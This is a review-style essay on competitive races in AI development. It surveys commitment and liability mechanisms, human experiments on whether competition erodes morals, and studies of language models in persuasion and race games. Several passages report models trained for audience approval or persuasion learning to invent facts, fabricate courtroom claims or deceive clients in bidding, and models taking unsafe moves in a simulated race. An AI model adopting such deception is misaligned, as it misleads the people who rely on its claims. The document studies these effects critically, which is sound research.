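With a lead of 0.4, an enmity of 1 and no pledge, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If *d* is 0.4 and every developer pledges half its winnings, enmity falls to 0.625 and the leader's safety level rises to 0.64, which cuts the risk of disaster from 60% to 36%. A pledge of about 71% brings complete safety and raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.71, because the added safety is worth more to the leader than the money it gives away. The runner-up also gains.

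The paper's main example has two developers, with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2. If both pledge all their winnings before they know who is ahead, the risk falls from 23% to zero. Both expect to gain if *d* is below about 0.4. Developers with a higher *d* also gain from joining when there are more competitors, when capabilities are closer together or when enmity is higher, because the clause then removes more danger.

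The paper uses an assurance contract to bring developers in, so the clause applies only if every competitor signs. It finds that developers who learn their positions during the race would usually still prefer to have the clause, and concludes that an early promise is credible. That conclusion covers the period before anyone has won. Afterwards, a winner in the example with a 71% pledge could raise its payoff from 0.71 to 1 by keeping everything. The courts would have to stop it, but O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. If rivals expect the winner to default, enmity returns to 1 and the leader's safety returns to 0.4.

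The clause also does little to deter a developer that races because it does not trust a rival with the technology. Having the rival donate its profits would not reassure that developer.

### Penalties and liability

A penalty for going fast works on Low Advantage without requiring the developers' consent. In the first table, it must exceed 2 to make Careful the better choice whatever the rival does. A smaller penalty can backfire. If it is 1.5, going fast against a careful rival yields 3.5, which is still better than the 3 from being careful, but going fast against a fast rival yields −0.5, which is worse than the 0 from being careful. Each developer then does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one is likely to end up careful while the other goes fast, and the careful developer loses.

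A regulator that catches only one violation in four must charge four times as much as one that catches every violation, so the penalty in this example would have to exceed 8. The regulator also needs jurisdiction over every serious competitor, because developers outside its reach keep the full advantage of going fast.

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it occurs. In Tan's example of two players racing to deploy AGI, the payoff from deploying first is 20 higher than the payoff from following, and the system has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. A liability of more than 40 for a disaster, imposed only on the deploying company, would remove the incentive to deploy first, provided the company survived to pay it.

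Courts cannot impose liability until they decide who is responsible, which is hard when one company builds a model and another uses it. Askell and colleagues give facial recognition as an example. A company may prefer to build a system that nobody can use to suppress political speech, but the safeguards may cost more than they earn if the law doesn't hold the company liable for misuse. In 2018, Microsoft asked governments to require such safeguards, which would also have bound its competitors.

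### An intermediary that charges for cooperation

A developer may also cooperate because cooperation is profitable. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an intermediary that arranges deals in which laboratories share computing power, data and research findings. The intermediary charges a fee and spends it on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The fee is a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others. It is necessary because the deals speed up AI development and leave less time for safety research.

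Suppose two laboratories are worth 100 each and a deal would make them worth 10 more in total. Finding a partner, settling who owns the results and checking compliance would cost them 8 if they did it themselves, so they will use the intermediary if its fee is below 8. If the deal raises the chance of disaster by three percentage points and a disaster would cost 200, the correct fee is 6, the expected loss from the added risk.

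Once the intermediary has introduced them, the laboratories could avoid the fee by dealing directly. Kapelko proposes excluding any laboratory that does so from future deals. With one deal a year and a discount factor of 0.9, each laboratory that avoided the fee would save 3 once but lose future deals worth 18.

Exclusion also requires the other laboratories to refuse private deals with the offender. Koons describes a similar weakness that Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found in Gauthier's theory. Players who refuse unfair terms discourage exploitation, but someone who accepts such terms gets more partners and still benefits from the others' refusals. Koons proposes that fair players shun both exploiters and anyone who deals with them.

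A more serious problem arises when the disaster is larger. If it would cost 1,000 instead of 200, the correct fee is 30, three times what the deal is worth. The laboratories would refuse to pay, and in this example they could still make a profit of 2 by dealing directly, with no money going to safety. Kapelko's mechanism therefore works for moderate harms but may fail for the catastrophes that motivate it.

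It can also fail if the research it funds makes AI more capable as well as safer. Kapelko proves that if this overlap is above a critical level, safety research cannot catch up however many deals the intermediary arranges. In a stricter version of the model, a very large number of deals is counterproductive if there is any overlap. He proposes funding only projects with low measured overlap, though he acknowledges that researchers still dispute how to judge some kinds of work. Even without overlap, doubling the number of deals shortens the time needed by only about 30% when safety research starts slowly.

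### When restraint earns money

Some precautions pay for themselves, so a developer has reason to adopt them without an agreement. Askell and colleagues summarise the usual economic argument that buyers pay less for unsafe products if they can tell which ones are safer, and that accidents damage a company's reputation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years therefore has a commercial reason to be careful. Waiting can also help a company, because a late entrant can copy the leader's research and learn what customers want and what the rules will be. Some studies that Askell and colleagues cite find that these advantages often outweigh those of going first.

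However, few buyers can inspect a complex AI model any better than they can inspect aircraft software. They also have less reason to pay to protect strangers than to protect themselves. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars in 2018 over a possible brake fault, the people at risk included pedestrians, who had no part in choosing the car.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models both sides of this problem. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation or lead to a fine. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do and then bargains with each agency over the price. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

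Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. Suppose there are five agencies with moderately similar services, and doubling safety training halves the cost of accidents. Under Tsoy's formulas, each agency aims for about 1.5 times the training that would maximise the industry's total profit. But increasing the number of agencies from two to five lowers each one's target by about 17%, because each sells less and so gains less from preventing accidents.

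The provider has a weaker incentive because its training makes every agency's chatbot safer, but it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. If it charges a subscription and has half the bargaining power, it recovers half. When the agencies also train the model themselves and the provider's training has strongly diminishing returns for them, the provider does only a quarter of the training that would maximise joint profit. The agencies make up the difference, so the chatbots are no less safe, but each agency repeats work that the provider could have done once for all of them. Together the agencies would gain by paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates with it separately.

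If the agencies leave all the training to the provider, a shortfall does make the chatbots less safe. Tsoy finds that the provider invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges for each unit of text, since charging by use discourages the agencies from using the model. A regulator could also require a minimum level of safety training from the provider. As long as the agencies still add their own, a moderate requirement raises the industry's total profit but lowers the provider's. A very strict requirement could drive the provider out of the market.

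Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it cannot show whether a careful frontier developer would lose customers to a careless one. It also covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes. Businesses reward the provider for safety because they expect to pay for the chatbot's mistakes, but they have little reason to pay to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

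## Experiments on whether competition erodes moral behaviour

In the models in the earlier sections, a developer's moral concern is fixed, and competition changes only how much the developer gives up by acting on it. Competition could also weaken the concern itself. In the opening section's first table, a developer that counts the danger to other people as a loss of 3 stays careful against a careful rival. If competition reduced that loss to 1, the developer would get 4 from going fast and only 3 from being careful, so it would race. Economists have looked for this effect in people, and computer scientists have run similar tests on language models.

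### A mouse's life for ten euros

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and markets*, offered people money in exchange for the death of a mouse. The mice were left over from animal research and would have died without the experiment, but the experimenters bought and cared for every mouse that a participant saved. Before choosing, participants watched a video of mice suffocating in gas.

In Falk and Szech's experiment, 57 of the 124 people who decided alone (46%) chose €10 over saving a mouse's life. In another condition, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20 in each of ten rounds, and a mouse died if they agreed. Of the 36 sellers, 26 (72%) were willing to accept €10 or less. According to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013), 76% were willing to trade in a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, and the average price fell to €5.10. Falk and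 Szech found only small differences between individual and market decisions when the choice had no moral content.

The falling price is weak evidence that morals eroded. With nine sellers and seven buyers, at least two sellers must go without a deal, so sellers undercut one another. The price can therefore drop even if the lowest price each seller would accept stays the same.

In the larger market, one or two sellers can refuse without saving any mice, because seven others can still trade. A seller who cares about how many mice die, but not about taking part in the killing, therefore has less reason to refuse. The developers in Tan's model of a race to deploy AGI reason the same way.

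### Ten chances to give in

Falk and Szech's individual participants decided once, whereas their traders had ten rounds. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) separated the effect of trading from the effect of repetition, using 604 students in Zurich. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but the experimenters would then withhold a 60-franc donation for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. In the market conditions, two people bargained over the 20 francs, while in the others, one person decided which splits to accept and the second had no say. Of 62 other students asked whether most people would consider taking the money acceptable, 61 expected disapproval.

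The table shows the share of participants willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less. For the ten-round conditions, it uses each person's lowest price in any round, as Falk and Szech did.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **One person decides** | 41% | 69% |
| **Two people bargain** | 42% | 75% |

Moving from the top left to the bottom right reproduces Falk and Szech's result. Most of that change comes from repetition, and the differences between the rows are small enough to be due to chance.

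Repetition matters partly because naming a low price in a single round is enough to count as a lapse. Among the people who decided alone for ten rounds, 41 named the same price every time, and 41% of them would accept 10 francs or less. The other 57 changed their price at least once, and 89% of them would accept 10 francs or less judged by their lowest price, compared with 42% judged by their highest. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat a moral choice in one round as permission for a selfish one in another. Using each person's median price reduces the effect of repetition but does not remove it. By that measure, about 57% accept 10 francs or less in both ten-round conditions.

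Repetition is therefore a danger even without competition. A developer that could skip a safety test at every release is tempted each time, and one lapse may be enough to cause harm.

Bartling and colleagues do not conclude that markets are harmless, and their samples do not rule out a moderate effect. With ten rounds, the data are compatible with bargaining raising the share by up to 17 percentage points or lowering it by up to 7.

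### Forty-five experiments on one question

Whether an experiment finds that competition erodes moral behaviour may depend on the kinds of competition and moral behaviour it tests. To find out how much, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked independent research teams to design online experiments with a competitive condition and a control. They randomly selected 50 of the 95 submitted designs and ran the 45 that the teams finished, with 18,123 participants in total, or about 400 per experiment.

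In one design, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and won a bonus if they reported more than a rival, so lying could help them win. In another, whoever did best among 25 people on a computer task won £10, and everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

When Huber and colleagues analysed every experiment in the same way, competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). For a yes-or-no choice where about half of people choose yes, that is a shift of roughly 4 percentage points. Falk and Szech found a 26-point difference, about six times as large.

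Competition clearly worsened behaviour in seven of the 45 experiments, clearly improved it in two and had no clear effect in the other 36. Some variation is expected by chance with samples of 400, but the true effects also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition improves behaviour in about three out of ten experimental designs.

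A study with a single design, such as the mouse experiment or the leprosy experiment, therefore provides little evidence about competition in general. Huber and colleagues calculate that one randomly chosen design would usually give a result between a harm of 0.48 standard deviations and a benefit of 0.31. Even an unlimited number of participants would narrow that range only slightly, to between a harm of 0.42 and a benefit of 0.25.

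Misconduct helped participants win in 26 of the 45 designs. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference in competition's effect between those designs and the other 19, where one might expect less damage, but they had too few designs to rule out a difference. The average effect also depends somewhat on which designs are included. In four designs, dropout rates differed between the two conditions, and the estimate without those four is 0.066. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no clear effect on average.

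The participants were strangers competing online for small sums, and nobody's job depended on the result. The experiments also left out selection, which drives the evolutionary models. An honest participant might lose a bonus but did not have to drop out of the experiment or copy the winner.

### Training language models to win

Training language models involves selection. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of characters with short biographies, who read competing texts and chose which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like.

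El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, a model writes several versions of a text, and training makes it more likely to produce text like the version the audience preferred. In text feedback, the model also learns to predict what audience members think of each version. Both methods make the model more likely to invent details if the audience more often prefers versions that contain them, even though neither method rewards false statements as such. Developers in the evolutionary models similarly copy whichever strategy earns more.

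The prompts told the models to stay faithful to their source material. GPT-4o checked the results and counted any number missing from the source as disinformation. In one case, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and a trained model wrote that there were 80. In another, a pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material.

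The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the amount by which the trained model's share of audience choices exceeded 50% when it competed with its untrained version.

| Setting and misconduct | Model | Gain (points) | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
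| | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 3.0 | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| | Llama | 4.9 | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| | Llama | 2.4 | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Misconduct rose in nine of the ten rows, but usually by less than two percentage points. The paper's abstract gives relative increases, which sound more dramatic. For example, the 188.6% rise in social media disinformation it reports is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama became more popular on social media while inventing fewer numbers.

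For sales and elections, the abstract also combines figures from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, when misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, and the marketing figure comes from Llama after text feedback. For elections, the 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama, but the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist language come from a Qwen run in which votes rose by only 2.4%.

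### What the simulated audience rewards

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. The trained models' average gains were at least as large as before. Misrepresentation in sales rose by an average of 18% relative to its starting rate, and populist language by 19%. But election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%.

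The experiment has a gap like the one Bartling and colleagues found in the mouse study. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, but not with models trained on randomly chosen texts. Some of the change may come from further training itself, regardless of which texts the audience prefers.

El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained model's version in 56% of 925 choices, close to the simulated result. Each participant made about 24 of these choices, so they are weaker evidence than 925 independent choices would be, but the significance test treats them all as independent. El and Zou also didn't examine whether invented details made the pitches appealing.

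A simulated customer never receives the product, so it cannot find out that the case isn't silicone, send it back or warn other buyers. The experiment therefore leaves out the damage to a seller's reputation that can make honesty profitable. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could check claims and penalise fabrication, and that a simulated audience may favour text in its own style. But they argue that simulated customers will be a realistic test if people start letting AI agents shop for them.

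When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company's safeguards blocked the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

### Misconduct without a rival

Models can learn misconduct without a competitor. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in 1,121 historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The prosecutor faced no defence lawyer and had a fixed list of evidence, so fabrications were easy to identify. A larger model played the juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three arguments. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability.

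With a sceptical juror, 100 training steps increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Fabricated claims increased from about one per case to more than six. Misrepresentation, pressure on the juror and logical argument were all among the tactics most closely associated with conviction. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion, so training could reinforce either.

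Wei and colleagues then tested several rules. Describing the forbidden tactics in the prompt reduced their use by 6% to 14% before training, but the reduction faded once the models were trained for persuasion. A model taught to recognise fabrications spotted them almost perfectly but used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

Changing the reward worked better. A deduction for each forbidden tactic cut the use of these tactics by more than half, but it also limited how persuasive the models became. The average rise in the juror's probability grew by about 27% over 200 steps, compared with 76% and 132% over 100 steps without the deduction. Models that first learned from a stronger model's honest arguments did better on both measures, using 61% to 72% fewer forbidden tactics while their persuasiveness grew by 31% to 49%. How much persuasiveness the models lost by being honest therefore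 depended partly on how good they already were at honest persuasion.

The same model played the juror and identified the forbidden tactics. Prosecutors may have learned to avoid what that model detects, and a different evaluator might find more misconduct.

Two other studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on how readily models drift towards deception. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six leading models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios, and a client chose the winner without being able to check the bidders' claims. Even without permission to deceive, the models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round bids. Each model then revised its own instructions after seeing how a bidding session had gone. When the rules allowed deception, one model's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it made more false claims.

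Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning that no rare alternative could displace it, but one revision is too few to establish that. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change in behaviour after 50 steps of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results. Training aimed at honesty made the model lie less often.

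The human and AI experiments test different pressures, which may explain why their effects differ so much in size. A few minutes of competition shifts people's behaviour by about 4 percentage points on average, and the direction varies with the design. Training repeatedly reinforces whatever succeeds, so even a slight advantage for false claims can build up, as it did in the Old Bailey cases. A company is more like AI training if sales alone determine which staff it promotes and which product changes it keeps.

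The Old Bailey penalties also come closest to measuring the competitive disadvantage of an ethical constraint. A persuader trained with them would probably lose to one trained without them, at least when the audience cannot check the facts.

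## The AI race game played by people and by AI models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han put people in a race where cutting corners was both faster and more dangerous, which none of the experiments in the previous section had done. They adapted the race from a game in the evolutionary models. A month later, a larger team that included both of them put language models in the same race.

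### The rules

Participants joined online through the recruitment site Prolific. The researchers matched them in pairs and asked each to run a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and risk. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Each choice also earned a small payoff in experimental units, with the participant's own payoff first:

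| | Competitor: Safe | Competitor: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant: Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Participant: Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who had moved further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Choosing Unsafe more often raised the risk of a setback, which wiped out everything a participant had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, someone who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% risk. Only the winner faced this risk, or both participants if they tied. A loser kept the payoffs from the rounds.

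The prize is far larger than the round payoffs, and a lead of half a step is enough to win it. If the competitor always chooses Safe, a participant who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds collects 110.4 units, with only a 10% chance of losing them even at a maximum risk of 90%. The expected payoff is about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe and tying. Always choosing Safe is therefore never an equilibrium strategy in this game, but starting safe and then copying the competitor is an equilibrium strategy when the maximum risk is 90%.

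### The registered predictions failed

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions publicly, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results. They expected participants to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected participants' attitudes to risk to predict how they played. To measure those attitudes, they first had each participant pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70.

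The data supported neither prediction. The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time with a maximum of 60%, and 56.4% of the time with a maximum of 90%. The difference is only 0.03 standard deviations and is opposite to the predicted direction. The two groups had 105 and 136 people, so the true difference could still be about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction. The choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play either.

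This result also counts against the evolutionary model of the game. When developers strongly favour copying whoever earns more, the model predicts 98% unsafe play at the 60% maximum and 2% at the 90% maximum. To fit what people did, Fernández Domingos and Han had to reduce the influence of payoffs so much that a developer has only a 62% chance of copying another who earns 50 units more.

The researchers recruited the 10% group later, after seeing that behaviour differed from their original predictions. Its participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time, and the difference from the other two groups is barely statistically significant. However, 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The differences are no longer statistically clear when adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

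### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then used 2,888 decisions to examine what happened within each race. They chose these analyses after the registered predictions had failed, so the findings need confirmation in a new experiment.

People tended to choose Unsafe just after their competitor had, and this is the clearest pattern in the results. In the main statistical models, a competitor's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by 1.8 to 2.4. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that raises the chance to about 65% to 70%. The effect is statistically significant in every version of the main analysis that includes it.

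The apparent copying is weaker in the type of model that the researchers registered in advance, which allows each pair its own baseline rate of unsafe play. The multiplier in that model is only 1.3 and just misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both people were reckless throughout. But early copying could also have made those pairs reckless, in which case the registered model understates the effect of copying.

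The effect in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has less support. When both participants had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (*p* = 0.048), so being behind raised them. Without an adjustment for each person's first-round choice, this effect is slightly smaller and no longer significant (*p* = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were if anything more likely to choose it again. A simpler model that averages over all these situations also gives a small estimate in the opposite direction to the title.

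Race position is hard to interpret because unsafe moves create leads. People who often choose Unsafe, for whatever reason, tend to be in front, which can hide the effect of a real fear of falling behind.

People who opened with Unsafe had 23% to 34% higher odds of choosing it later, but this effect is only marginally significant once the analysis includes the competitor's behaviour.

Even the copying effect may not be causal, since a competitor's last move may itself have been a reply to something the participant did earlier. Scripted competitors, whose moves the experimenters choose, would give a cleaner test. The experiment also had no group without a competitor, so it cannot show how much of the unsafe play came from competition. Huber and colleagues' 45 experiments included control groups for this purpose.

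### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race against copies of themselves, and collected 60 playing records for each model. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

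The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. The table gives the share of unsafe choices for people and for the five models with published figures at each level. The human figures leave out the first round.

| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
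| 60% | 55.8% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 72.3% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 69.9% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33% implies that it also chose Safe at a maximum risk of 60%. This pattern happens to suit two identical players. At a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 units each, slightly more than the 59 they would get by always choosing Safe. At 60%, always choosing Unsafe would get them only 27. But the model played only against its own copy, so it never faced a rival that exploited its caution.

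Pham and colleagues use "extreme policies" to mean that a model keeps to a narrow range of behaviour, which can be very safe or very unsafe. They used a clustering program to group the first five rounds of every record by moves and positions. It found eleven common patterns, and people used all of them. Claude Opus 5 kept entirely to two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three that were mostly safe. GPT-5.4-nano is an exception, since about half of its records fitted no common pattern. Its average is close to the human one, but the competitor's last move barely helped to predict its choices, although it was the best predictor of people's choices.

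The comparison exaggerates the contrast because it compares 340 different people with one model run many times. A single person who played 60 races might be just as repetitive. Still, companies that all delegated decisions to the same model could lose the variety found among human managers, and would all become careful or careless together.

Instructions changed the models' behaviour far more than the level of risk usually did. Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive running their company had one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk was almost unrelated to unsafe play. How careful an AI agent is in such a race may therefore depend mainly on what its owner tells it, and the owner is also under competitive pressure.

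It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Human participants had to pass a comprehension test, but Pham and colleagues report a full audit only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Its rate of unsafe play ranged from zero to about 33% when the researchers presented the same game through different stories.

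### Races among three to five companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, but only with the two OpenAI models. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies rose. GPT-5-nano chose it 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. The rates for GPT-5.4-nano were 84%, 87% and 84%.

These figures do not isolate the effect of having more rivals, because the payoffs changed too. The companies split 4 units of market income per round regardless of their number, and playing Safe costs each of them 1 unit. If everyone is safe, each company earns about 0.33 units per round in a race of three but loses 0.2 in a race of five, the largest size. If everyone is unsafe, each earns about 1.33 in a race of three and 0.8 in a race of five.

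When given no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, as the falling-behind account predicts. With the most daring descriptions, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect this reversal occurred because frequent unsafe moves had put the companies with daring executives in the lead, a problem that also complicates the human results.

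### What a private risk leaves out

As in the original model by Han and colleagues, a setback hurts only the company that took the risk. An unsafe move can make the competitor lose the prize, but it endangers nobody else, so someone who would never risk a stranger's life has no particular reason to avoid it. The experiment therefore measures risk-taking under rivalry and provides little evidence about whether rivalry weakens an ethical constraint. Researchers could test for this weakening by making a setback cancel a donation to charity, much as Bartling and colleagues did with the money for a patient's surgery.

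Because the loser is exempt from the risk, a participant can also do better by finishing second than by tying. With a maximum risk of 90%, two participants who choose Unsafe in all nine rounds can expect 6.8 units each. If one of them instead starts with Safe and then chooses Unsafe eight times, that participant finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 units for certain. If the loser also faced the risk built up by those eight choices, the expected payoff would drop to about 3.3 units. Coming second would not protect a company from a disaster that strikes everyone, as in the models with a shared hazard.

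The participants could not negotiate or inspect anything beyond what the screen showed, and they could punish a competitor only by choosing Unsafe themselves. But unlike real companies, they saw every move and the exact risk their competitor had built up, so they did not copy unsafe moves out of suspicion of hidden progress.

### Experiments with a shared danger or with ways to cooperate

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a game where disaster can strike the whole group. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, everyone loses their remaining units with a fixed probability. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, so the group does better by reaching the target only when the probability of loss is above one half.

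Four of the five models paid about a fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk and their money achieved nothing. When told that only their own payoff mattered, most models paid less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and a fair share at high risk. In earlier experiments with people, groups reached the target mostly when the risk was high.

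Steady contributors like these are easy to exploit, though they look dependable. When scripted partners never contributed, the target was out of reach and the best choice was to contribute nothing, but every model still contributed something. In mixed groups, one model that stopped contributing in the last round could make an otherwise successful group fail.

Huynh and colleagues then calculated which models would spread if agents copied those with higher payoffs. In a population of six, all in one group, the model that contributed least spread. Members of a group face the same outcome, so whoever contributes less always ends up with more. In a population of 30 that kept forming new groups, a model that contributed exactly its fair share spread instead, provided the risk was moderate or high. A few frontier developers that all compete with one another are more like the single group than the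 larger population.

Most models cooperated steadily in this game, whereas several chose Unsafe in most rounds of the race. The difference may be due to this game's shared danger, its lack of a prize for coming first, or its instructions, which called the loss a "disaster" and said that the group "must" reach its target. The two studies also tested mostly different models.

Role-play allows a richer setting but less experimental control. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) studied Intelligence Rising, a facilitated strategy game in which people play government leaders and company executives. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), the game's developers found that companies generally end up racing, and that they stress safety to governments while often giving it less priority internally. Without a control group, such sessions cannot measure how much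 a particular rule would change the result.

Fernández Domingos and Han want future versions of their race to include commitments, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns. *CoopEval* (2026) already tests language models with related arrangements, including reputation, mediators and contracts, but it uses four standard games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and none of them is a race. No one has yet tested whether such arrangements would stop one unsafe move from leading to another in a race.

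## What other industries show about ethics under competition

Unlike participants in laboratory markets and simulated races, companies in older industries have had to choose between following costly rules and staying in business, and economists have measured what some of them did.

### How competition can change conduct without changing values

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that competition, not just greed, spreads practices such as child labour and manipulating company accounts. He assumes that business owners value ethical conduct but spend less on it when their income falls, as they do with most goods. A company that adopts a cheaper, unethical practice can lower its prices. Its rivals then earn less and become less willing to pay for ethical conduct.

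Suppose an owner would give up at most a tenth of his profit to avoid employing children, and hiring adults instead costs him $50,000 more a year. With a profit of $1 million, he would pay up to $100,000, so he hires adults. If rivals that employ children push prices down until his profit is $400,000, he would pay only $40,000, so he starts hiring children too, even though his values haven't changed.

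Competition spreads misconduct only when the misconduct is profitable. In Shleifer's example, a bribe that lets an importer avoid a tariff cuts the importer's costs, so competitors have to match it. But when an official demands a bribe on top of the normal price of a permit, the company's costs rise, which gives it a reason to report the official.

Companies with profits to spare can resist competitive pressure for longer. Shleifer expects protests to influence Nike, which earns extra from its brand, but not businesses that barely survive. Large or fashionable companies may still be vulnerable. During the technology boom of the late 1990s, many young companies funded their operations by selling shares, and he suggests some might not have survived without making their accounts look better. An AI developer that depends on investors for its computing power could face similar pressure.

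Shleifer nevertheless expects competition to favour ethics in the long run, because it makes societies richer and richer societies pay more for ethical conduct, through private choices and through governments that enforce rules. He also thinks that growing wealth changes people's views of what is ethical, usually for the better. But this may take generations, which is too slow to prevent irreversible harm.

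His paper offers examples rather than measurements, and the result depends on what owners value. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) find in a theoretical model that intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who judge their actions by the consequences. But it may lower the standards of non-profits and of unusually ethical suppliers.

### Garages that pass dirty cars

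New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions. Drivers want their cars to pass, while other people breathe most of the pollution. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot compete by charging less, but they can attract drivers by being lenient.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the next year. It cites annual service and repair costs of about $2,200 for one popular model and a typical gross margin of 50%. For such a car, an honest failing result would cost the garage at most about $120 a year in expected gross profit.

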